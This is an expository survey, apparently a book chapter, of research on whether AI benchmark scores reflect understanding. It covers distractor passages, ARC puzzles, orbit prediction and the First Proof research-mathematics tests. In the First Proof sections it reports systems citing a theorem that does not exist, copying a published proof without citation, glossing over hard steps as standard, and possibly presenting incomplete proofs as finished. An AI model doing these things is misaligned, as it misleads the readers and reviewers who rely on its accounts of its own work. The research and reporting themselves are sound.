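All these models are old now, and the closest tests of newer ones measure related gaps instead of repeating the experiment. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge a proposed answer with how well they list all the acceptable ones. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 was 26 percentage points worse at listing than at judging on an algorithmic task, and Claude Opus 4.8 was 8 points worse. Both also had a large gap on programming tasks. On the algorithmic task, switching reasoning on raised GPT-5.1's listing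 score from 67% to 98% and nearly closed its gap, while Opus's gap shrank to 3.5 points. So at least part of the problem goes away when a model works through the question first.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models can tell when a term appears in the wrong context, but they often miss a falsified definition when the context is right, and they sometimes reject correct definitions. The paper attributes this to models knowing the terms well but having only a superficial grasp of how the concepts relate. If a model can write a good definition but can't reliably recognise a bad one, its definition is poor evidence that it understands the concept.

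### An irrelevant passage in an economics exam

A tester can avoid the comparison with people by changing a problem slightly and comparing a model's answers to the two versions. Suppose that a firm can sell *q* units at a price of 10 − *q*, and that each unit costs 2 to make. Its profit is 8*q* − *q*², which is highest when *q* is 4. If the firm also paid 5 for its licence last year and can't get the money back, the best output is still 4, because the firm has lost the 5 whatever it does. A student who learned to solve the first version by imitation, without understanding why the answer is 4, might try to use the 5 somewhere.

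In the best-known experiment of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues modified grade-school word problems from GSM8K. Adding one irrelevant clause reduced models' accuracy by up to 65%. The GSM8K problems were public and elementary, so it was unclear whether accuracy would also drop on harder problems that models have not seen.

For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and kept them private. Each problem has one verified answer and comes in two versions. One version includes an extra passage, typically 37 words long, that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times with a request to explain and five times without, producing 45,402 scored responses. Another model, Grok 4.3, marked most of them, and a second marker agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample.

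The models answered 58.7% of the clean problems correctly. The extra passage cut accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 18 points. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse, and the largest loss was 27.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.2 points. A model's accuracy on the clean problems was unrelated to how much accuracy it lost.

Reasoning didn't help much here, unlike in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and those with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but didn't reduce the drop caused by the passage.

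Adding the passage reduced the share of explanations with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the final answer followed from the reasoning about as often (85.9% without the passage and 84.6% with it). A reader who checked only whether the answer followed from the reasoning would therefore have missed most of the harm. Akimitsu also reports that models rated the problems slightly easier with the passage included, by 0.18 points on a ten-point scale. The title's "more confident" is partly based on this result, which is only marginally significant.

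The experiment shows that a model's correct answer to a problem is often a poor guide to whether it can still solve the problem with a distraction added. It's less clear how much this tells us about understanding. Students are also misled by irrelevant details, partly because they expect everything in an exam question to matter, and no students took this test for comparison. There was also no version with a plainly irrelevant passage of the same length, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from the extra text rather than its misleading content. The problems are private, so few people can check that each added passage is irrelevant. The experiment did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

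### Estimating ability from many scores

Each of these experiments changes one thing and measures the effect on the score. Another approach is to try to infer statistically what produced the scores of many AI models on many benchmarks. Psychologists do this with latent factor models, which explain a large set of test scores by a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. Kearns shows why this goes wrong for language models.

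If children aged 6 to 16 took reading and arithmetic tests, the older children would do better at both. The scores would rise and fall together, and a factor model would produce one powerful "general ability" factor that was mostly age. Size has a similar effect in language models. Larger models tend to score higher on nearly everything, so the main factor tracks the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network.

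Computer scientists' scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size. The versions that estimate abilities from benchmark scores don't account for measurement error, so they count quirks of a particular test, such as wrong answer keys, as part of the ability.

Kearns combines the two in what the thesis calls a structured capabilities model. For one ability and one benchmark, a simplified version is

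ability = *b* × size + whatever size does not explain

score = *a* × ability + error.

The numbers *a* and *b* measure how strong each dependence is, and the computer estimates them from all the scores at once. Size can affect a score only through an ability, and a fault specific to one benchmark should end up in the error. Kearns fitted this model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard. It fitted better than the latent factor model when the comparison accounted for complexity. The dominant factor that seemed to represent size also disappeared. The new model predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law method did.

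This method improves on treating a benchmark score as the ability itself, but it can only separate causes that produce different patterns in the data. If contamination raised a model's scores on every mathematics test, the method could not distinguish it from mathematical ability. It also could not detect a potemkin if the benchmarks all tested whether the model could define concepts and none tested whether it could use them. The method is also difficult to apply to the leading models, because developers usually don't publish the sizes of those models.

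### Languages that nobody has written

Potemkins and red herrings show where models fail, but they don't by themselves show that models only repeat familiar patterns of words. Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, and people often use the phrase for the stronger claim that a model's output depends only on surface statistics, such as which words tend to occur together. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim with invented languages. The models received an English description of each language but no examples of it, and the correct output was text that ordinary statistics would make very unlikely.

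Researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen, with Qwen's reasoning mode both on and off, and collected 50 outputs per model for each task. In one task, the prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English and asked for a story in a language built from them. A control prompt contained the same list but asked for a story in ordinary English. If the models merely echoed their prompts, both prompts should have produced similar text. In GPT-4o's stories, the rare pairs typically made up 57% of all letter pairs in the original task and 0.2% in the control. Llama, the only model that had not been further trained to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference.

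Another task was to add an irrelevant second verb, marked with the ending "-qw", to every main verb. When also told that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less similar pairs. Nearby verbs in English usually have related meanings, so the models had to go against a strong pattern.

In the two hardest tasks, models translated between two invented languages. In one task, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future tense in the second, so copying the ending changed the meaning. The other task combined about 17 rules, and its correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. With reasoning on, Qwen reached a typical similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen occasionally matched the answer keys exactly.

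An exact match under so many unfamiliar rules is very hard to explain by surface statistics. Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. These results are good evidence that at least some models can form an abstract rule from a description and apply it. The researchers describe them as an existence proof and do not claim that the models understand as people do.

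The result is compatible with the potemkin experiments, since GPT-4o was tested in both. It followed a description of an invented language that nobody had ever written, but it also explained a rhyme scheme and then rhymed "out" with "soft". Together, the experiments show that GPT-4o can sometimes act on an abstract rule but often fails to, even when it can state the rule correctly.

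## ARC puzzles and planetary orbits, where outputs can be right and the rule wrong

GPT-4o could state a rule about rhymes and then break it. A solver can also do the reverse, giving the right output by following a rule that nobody intended. Researchers have looked for such rules behind answers to coloured-grid puzzles and predictions of planetary orbits.

### A puzzle with two solutions

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test general reasoning rather than memorised knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC uses final-answer scoring, which requires every cell to be right and gives no credit for the rule itself.

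Models usually receive the grids as digits, with each digit standing for one of ten colours. In this example, each grid is a single row.

| | Colours | Digits | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | blue, red, green | 1 2 3 | red (2) |
| Second pair | cyan, yellow, green | 8 4 3 | yellow (4) |
| New grid | red, magenta, orange | 2 6 7 | ? |

The intended rule is to keep the cell in the middle, which gives magenta. Somebody working with digits could instead keep the middle-sized number, which also fits both pairs and gives magenta. The two rules give different answers for a row such as orange, red, magenta (7 2 6), where the middle cell is red (2) but the middle-sized number is 6 (magenta). A person looking at colours would be unlikely to think of the second rule, since colours have no obvious order.

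A very similar puzzle appears in ConceptARC, a 2023 set of 480 puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", and meant to be easy for people. In early results reported in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), people got 91% right and GPT-4 got 25%.

### Asking models for the rule

By 2025 the best models had caught up with people on these puzzles, at least when they received them as digits. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked whether the models had also found the intended rules. They gave ConceptARC to OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and required each answer to include the output grid and the rule in words. They then sorted the rules into intended rules, unintended rules that still fit the examples, and wrong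 rules that did not fit them. For comparison, they sorted the rules people had written in the 2023 study in the same way.

For the puzzle about the middle colour, one person wrote that you select the colour in the middle. Claude produced the correct grid, but its rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one.

The table covers the runs in which models could use Python. The second column of figures combines puzzles with right and wrong grids.

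| Solver | Format | Correct grid | Stated the intended rule | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | digits | 76% | 57% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | digits | 60% | 46% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | digits | 55% | 58% | 19% |
| o3 | images | 29% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | images | 6% | 24% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | images | 7% | 14% | 39% |
| People | images | 73% | at least 54% | 7% |

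When the grids were given as digits, o3 was slightly more accurate than people, who got 73% right on their first attempts. But 21% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended rule and another 6% with a wrong one, compared with 3% and 4% for people. About 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding these raises people's total from 7% to 9%, a third of o3's 27%.

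Some of the unintended rules used the digits as numbers, as in the small example. Others relied on a feature that happened to coincide with the right answer. In one puzzle, the solver had to find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This makes some sense because the shapes on top hide part of the bottom one, and it worked for every grid in that puzzle. The rule would fail if the bottom shape were almost fully visible and a shape above it were full of holes.

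Accuracy can also make a model look worse than it is. When the puzzles came as images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, Gemini four times as often. They often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. Even when the puzzles came as digits, Claude stated the intended rule for 276 of the 480 puzzles and o3 for 275, although o3's accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher. Claude seems to have found the rule just as often as o3 but made more mistakes in applying it, so ranking the two by correct grids would wrongly suggest that o3 was much better at finding rules. A few of Claude's grids were counted as wrong only because of their format, such as commas between the rows.

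An obvious weakness of the comparison with people is that the people saw pictures. If they had worked from rows of digits, they might have taken numerical shortcuts too. Beger and colleagues concede that nobody has tested this. They reply that other people have cited high scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that this inference fails whatever people would do with digits. That seems right, but it means the study is better evidence about what ARC scores show than about how models differ from people.

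### Whether the stated rule is the one the model used

A model that writes down a rule may have found its answer some other way. People also misreport their own reasons, and training makes language models good at producing plausible explanations.

The researchers checked whether each grid matched what the stated rule would produce. It did in 98% of cases for o3 working with digits, and in more than 90% for every model and format. But this check can't settle the cases that matter most, where an unintended rule happens to produce the right grid. The intended rule would produce the same grid, so the grid doesn't show which rule the model used.

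The wrong grids are more informative. When the puzzles were given as digits, o3 stated 137 unintended rules that fitted the examples. Its grid was right in 76 of these cases and wrong in 61. Since nearly all its grids matched its stated rules, most of those 61 must be the wrong grids that follow from the unintended rules. If o3 had been using the intended rule but describing it badly, it should have got most of the 137 right, as it did in 264 of the 275 cases where it stated the intended rule. So the stated rules seem to be some evidence of how o3 reached its answers, though they may leave out a lot.

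Another experiment by the same team does not rely on the model's stated reasons. The team replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves every puzzle intact but removes the numerical order. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the public ARC puzzles fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. This drop would be expected if the model had been using the digits as numbers. It could also mean that the model is more used to reading grids of digits, perhaps because it had trained on ARC puzzles in that form.

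More test grids can also separate one rule from another, as the row 7 2 6 does. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles on the ConceptARC themes and used it to make 1,600, each with ten test grids. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If its mistakes had been random slips, equally likely on every grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. So it probably had a reliable rule for some puzzles. In most, it solved some grids but not others, perhaps because its rule only partly worked or because it slipped on the harder grids.

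Mondorf and colleagues also examined the network's internal states. These tended to be similar for puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, even when the puzzles looked different. A puzzle's internal state was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The model therefore has some information about the type of rule, but the researchers note that they haven't shown that it uses this information to solve the puzzle.

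The potemkin experiments suggested a further test, asking models to use the same rule in several ways. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) asked models to write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct grid for 84–89% of 400 public ARC puzzles, and two Chinese models did so for 63% and 73%. The models passed all five tests on only 21–58% of these puzzles, and on 1–8% of 50 new ones.

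These figures need some care because occasional slips add up when a model has to pass every test, as in the potemkin experiments, and most of the models ran with little time to reason. It's also unclear how people would do, since the only human check was that at least one colleague could solve each new puzzle in the ordinary way. It is more telling that models often contradicted a rule for which they had written a correct program. They did each task in a separate conversation, so a model that states the right rule in one conversation may not apply it in another.

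### ARC scores in late 2026

The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists these results for November 2026.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
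|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

Much smaller systems have improved too. ARC Prize also runs a contest for systems that can work offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model writes, and 99.9% with one that also keeps its earlier reasoning. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game. No leading model had got past the first level of that game with the official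 harness. A low score may therefore show only that the harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning.

All these scores still measure only outputs, but a very high score limits how often a model can rely on unintended rules. o3's unintended rules gave the wrong grid 45% of the time. If a newer model's were equally unreliable, it could use them on only about 3% of the puzzles and still score 98.5%. This estimate is rough, because the o3 figure comes from ConceptARC and a newer model may find shortcuts that fail less often. Still, a quarter of o3's correct answers rested on unintended rules, and that doesn't mean a quarter of GPT-6.2's do.

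### A model that predicts orbits

Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Kepler could predict where the planets would be but could not explain why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained it with a force that acts between any two bodies:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

The masses are *m*₁ and *m*₂, the distance between the bodies is *r*, and *G* is a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from this law and Newton's laws of motion. The same laws also apply to many other things, such as falling stones and tides.

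Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Each system was a list of the positions of the sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals, and the model had to predict the next position. Its predictions became extremely accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planets stayed still.

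### The inductive bias probe

Many rules fit any finite set of examples, so a learner has to favour some ways of generalising over others. These preferences are its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that has learned Newton's mechanics should use those mechanics to generalise when it learns something new from a few examples.

Their method is easiest to see in another experiment, in which a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and at each step moves right, moves left or stays put. A model first learns to predict the next move from the earlier ones. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so a model that keeps track of the position should treat them alike.

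To find out whether it does, the researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random. They train a copy of the model further on 100 lists of moves, each with the label of its final position, and ask it to label new lists. Then they start again with another copy and other random labels, 100 times in all. If *m*(*x*) is the label that a copy gives to a list *x*, the probe estimates two quantities:

respecting state = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) when *x* and *x*′ end at the same position)

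distinguishing state = 1 − P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) when they end at different positions)

A model that gave every list the same label would do perfectly at respecting state and fail at distinguishing it. The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The transformer always ranked a legal next move first, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

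For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These vary continuously, so the researchers replaced the 0s and 1s with numbers calculated from the state, and measured how far apart the model's predictions were instead of whether they were equal. They compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model given the true state. The orbit model did badly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

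The probe can miss useful knowledge, however. Vafa and colleagues also tested transformers on the board game Othello, and one trained on millions of games did no better on the probe than one with no such training. Yet after further training to say which player had more pieces on the board, the first was right 96% of the time and the second 75%. The first had clearly learned something about the board, and it seems to have kept track of as much of it as it needed to predict moves. When the researchers trained a related network to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction often had pieces wrong but still gave the right set of legal next moves.

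### The force laws

The researchers also tested for Newton's law directly by training the orbit model further to predict the force on a planet. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. They did this for five random samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies.

| Sample | Formula that the search found |
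|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | *F* ∝ (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | *F* ∝ cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | *F* ∝ cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

These formulas make no physical sense, and three of the five don't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when it used the oracle's predictions, so the method can work.

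The results are good evidence that the model had not learned Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each galaxy, but this probably reads too much into the formulas. The five samples came at random from one pool, and the same trained model made all the predictions. The formulas may differ mostly because the search found no good one and returned a different bad one each time.

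A heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same orbit around a much heavier sun, so a list of positions reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass. The force depends on that mass, so positions alone aren't enough to predict it. The researchers allowed for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training data. Since the masses don't change along an orbit, the model only had to work out the effect of distance. In a separate test on our own solar system, they scaled the forces so that the masses made no difference, and the predictions were still poor.

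### Kepler's ellipses in a changed model

The orbit model had 109 million parameters and was trained only on orbits, so large general models may not fail in the same way. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from an orbit and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to predict the other values. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, so the difficulty was presumably in recognising that it applied. But the test covered only five orbits, and all three models are now old.

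*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit model learned the wrong rule because of its design. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated them as separate symbols, like words, so it had to learn from scratch which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Without a planet's exact position, a model can't calculate the planet's distance from the sun, let alone the force on it.

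Liu and colleagues therefore gave their models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many earlier positions the model could see. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the model's internal states almost perfectly, and the force less precisely. With only two positions, the reverse was true.

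A short calculation explains the second result. If no force acted on a planet, it would repeat its last step, moving from **r**ₜ to 2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁. Any departure from that point is roughly the acceleration times the square of the time step. To predict accurately from only two positions, a model therefore has to calculate something very close to the force. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and follow the curve.

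The model that fitted ellipses was better at predicting far ahead, because using many positions makes it less sensitive to errors in any one of them. So a leaderboard for orbit prediction would rank Kepler's method above Newton's.

This reply shows that a transformer can represent gravitational force, but not that it would discover Newton's law without help, because the researchers had to know which restriction would favour it. The sun also had the same mass in every example, so the model never had to learn how force depends on mass. Finally, the researchers looked for the force in the network's internal states. Finding it there doesn't show that the model would use it in a new task, which Vafa's probe requires.

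People also predict well with wrong theories. Astronomers used Ptolemy's system, with the earth at the centre, for more than a thousand years. Newton's law of gravity gives slightly wrong results for Mercury's orbit, but it would be odd to say that he understood nothing about gravity. The probe compares a model with one theory that the researchers choose in advance, so a model that fails it may still have learned a different one. The original orbit model might have learned something like Kepler's ellipses, which the probe did not test for. On the view that understanding is a set of abilities, that would count as some understanding of orbits, but it would not help the model predict how a stone falls.

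## First Proof, where mathematicians graded research proofs

In the First Proof project, mathematicians grade AI systems' proofs of results from current research. A proof at least gives an argument, whereas a coloured grid or a predicted position doesn't show how the solver arrived at it. In *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI*, Howlett (2026) reports that the project's founders were frustrated with AI companies that announced mathematical results without being open about how they got them.

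In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set out to test what AI systems could prove without an expert's help. Most existing tests used contest questions, and several of the research-level ones asked for short answers that a program could check. Published theorems were unsuitable because AI systems search the literature so well that it is hard to tell whether they worked out a proof or found it. The group therefore chose results that its members had proved for their own research but not yet published. Most were lemmas, which are smaller results used to prove a larger one.

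### Ten questions and a week to answer them

The eleven mathematicians posted ten questions on 5 February 2026, along with encrypted copies of their own proofs, each about five pages or shorter. Anyone could try any system on the questions, with full web access, until they released the proofs on 13 February.

The group had already tried the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, two of the best public models at the time. According to Howlett (2026), the models solved two of the ten, and a nearly identical proof of one of those turned out to exist already (*First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*).

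One of the failures was a correct construction that explains nothing. Lauren Williams of Harvard asked for a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random between states, that would spend a specified share of its time in each state. The shares came from a complicated formula, and Williams wanted rules for the jumps that didn't use the formula. The models' best answer was the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard recipe that uses the desired shares to set the rules for the jumps. The resulting chain has the right shares, but the recipe works for any list of shares, so it reveals nothing about these in particular. Williams had ruled out such answers in the question.

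AI systems did much better on Tamara Kolda's problem, which asked for an efficient way to solve a large system of equations. The best AI answer gave a faster method than Kolda's own, using an idea that Kolda had missed and that seemed obvious in hindsight. Kolda then found the main idea in an earlier paper, which the answer hadn't cited. The answer clearly improved a reader's understanding, but it's weaker evidence that the AI understood the problem, since the AI may have got the idea from that paper.

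### Unreleased systems and human help

OpenAI and Google did better with systems that the public couldn't use. OpenAI judged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct. It had counted a sixth, for problem 2, but changed its mind after reading the official comments and other mathematicians' analysis. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved six problems and gave no answer to the other four. Together, the two companies' solutions covered eight problems. But Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models had also produced thousands of pages of garbage.

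It was hard to tell how much of this the systems had done alone. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy. They also asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. Google's staff didn't intervene while Aletheia was working, but they chose between answers from two versions of it. Feng and colleagues point out that a request for clarification may contain no mathematics and still help a great deal, because it takes an expert to know which step to ask about.

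Correctness was also hard to settle. Google consulted seven mathematicians about Aletheia's proof for problem 8. Five accepted it, and none found an error. They disagreed about whether some sketchy steps needed more than the minor revisions a journal would ask for. So even a careful count of solved problems depended partly on how much detail a reader expects.

### The second batch

The organisers ran the next round of tests themselves, in June 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that they accepted only systems that relied on publicly available models. Each system received ten new problems and had 24 hours to answer, with no human input. The human proofs were up to eight pages long.

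Four systems took part. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro with a simple prompt. The other three were university teams' harnesses, programs that call models repeatedly and have them check each other's work. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and UCLA's harness mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Thirty specialists graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. At least two reviewed each proof, and the organisers combined the reviews into one of four verdicts. An error called for minor rather than major revisions if the referee trusted any competent specialist to fix it without a further check.

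| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil solved six problems and GPT-5.5 Pro solved five, counting proofs that needed minor revisions. Only two of each system's proofs were essentially flawless. The larger numbers measure correctness better, since most of the minor revisions concerned citations or writing. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports six solutions for ProofCouncil, while Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports "six or seven" for the best system. The seventh may be problem 6, which ProofCouncil never answered because of errors on OpenAI's servers.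 GPT-5.5 Pro solved that problem, and Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that ProofCouncil would have too.

Together, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems. We can't infer that AI could prove 70% of the lemmas mathematicians needed that summer, because the organisers had tested the candidates on several slightly weaker models and removed any they solved. They removed only two, however, so the selection probably didn't make the test much harder.

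The organisers published the problems, the human and AI proofs, the referees' reports, the code, the logs and the cost of each attempt. Without the logs, ProofCouncil's missing answer to problem 6 would have looked like a mathematical failure. In its prompt, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 Pro not to return until it had a complete proof, which may have encouraged it to present incomplete proofs as finished. Now that the problems and proofs are public, nobody can use the same problems again as an unseen test, and Abouzaid and colleagues estimated in February that a typical mathematician comes across only a few suitable questions a year.

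### A shaken string and a four-dimensional box

The referees were most impressed by ProofCouncil's answer to problem 5. The problem concerns an elastic string, fixed at both ends, that random noise shakes constantly. The string also gets an upward push wherever its height is exactly zero. Over time, it may settle into a statistical pattern in which some shapes are common and others rare. The task was to decide whether more than one such pattern is possible.

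The answer is no, but the push is too concentrated for the usual methods to prove it. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks to find a proof. ProofCouncil found a different one. It first showed that shapes with no chance of occurring without the push also have no chance with it, and then used a classical argument. All three referees judged the proof essentially flawless, and one of its intermediate results was stronger than the corresponding result in the human proof.

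GPT-5.5 Pro failed the same problem. At the decisive step, it cited a theorem as if it held for every starting shape. The theorem holds for almost every shape, but the problem's whole difficulty lay in the exceptions. Yet ProofCouncil relied mostly on the same model and spent $313 on this problem, compared with $11 for GPT-5.5 Pro alone. One failed attempt can therefore be weak evidence of what a model could do with more attempts and checking.

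No system solved problem 4, which Larry Guth of MIT contributed. It concerns boxes in four dimensions. Suppose somebody stretches, squashes and folds one box until it covers another, without increasing the area of any surface inside it. Lengths can still grow, because a surface can get longer in one direction if it gets narrower in the other. The task is to prove that if the original box is much thinner than the target, it must have either a large enough face or a large enough volume to compensate.

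GPT-5.5 Pro claimed to prove this by citing a theorem nearly identical to the problem, but the earlier Guth paper it cited contains no such theorem. Momus relied on two inequalities that a quick check disproves. Doubling both boxes in every dimension multiplies one side of each inequality by 16 and the other by 32, so neither can hold for boxes of every size. ProofCouncil spent $951, made some real progress and stated clearly that it had not proved the result.

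Guth had solved this problem in about two weeks, working on it a third of the time. Problem 6 took two mathematicians four or five months of serious effort, yet both GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness solved it essentially flawlessly. So the time a problem takes people is a poor guide to whether an AI system will solve it. Williams suggested to Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems were further from anything in the literature, though not necessarily harder.

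### Copied labels and missing explanations

Problem 2 shows that a system can use the literature well and still treat it badly. If you give a strip of paper a half twist and join its ends, you get a Möbius band. In 2025 Richard Schwartz of Brown University published a proof that a smooth paper Möbius band that doesn't pass through itself must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper with triangles that change shape in a prescribed way, so that the published theorem no longer applied directly.

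Three systems solved the new problem by adapting Schwartz's earlier proof, while Momus mistakenly applied the old theorem directly. Schwartz had expected that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could adapt it fairly quickly. On Hills's account of understanding, grasping an argument includes being able to carry it over to a similar case, so the three adapted proofs are some evidence that those systems had grasped Schwartz's proof.

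But ProofCouncil's version followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places, even reusing the labels B, T, D and H, and never cited it. The UCLA version also reused the labels without citing the paper. Referees would have treated this as plagiarism in a human submission. Citations were a problem almost everywhere. Nine of GPT-5.5 Pro's ten answers had missing or incorrect citations, although it was prompted to cite carefully.

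Many proofs also treated routine steps in meticulous detail and then rushed through the hardest one, sometimes by calling it standard. This makes errors hard to find, because readers look for the difficulty where the argument is longest. Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, quotes the Fields Medalist Martin Hairer as saying that it takes a lot of effort to convince yourself that such a proof is right.

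Even the best proofs could be unhelpful to readers. One referee wrote that GPT-5.5 Pro's solution to problem 6 followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". It still received the top grade. Referees had little choice under the rules, because they had to give most weight to correctness and could not grade a correct, comprehensible proof below minor revisions, however badly written.

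Commenting on his own problem in the first batch, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford had already described what a proof can offer beyond correctness. The best public models' proofs contained an error in how they fitted local pieces of a surface together. Long calculations could repair the error, but they would become extremely burdensome in any more general version of the problem. The human proof avoids most of the calculation, and experts can readily extend it to other spaces. The repaired proof and the human one would get the same score for correctness.

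### The rest of the research cycle

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues describe mathematical research as a cycle of asking questions, developing frameworks for answering them, and solving them. First Proof tests only the solving. They consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as solving, but say they have no concrete proposals for experiments to measure it.

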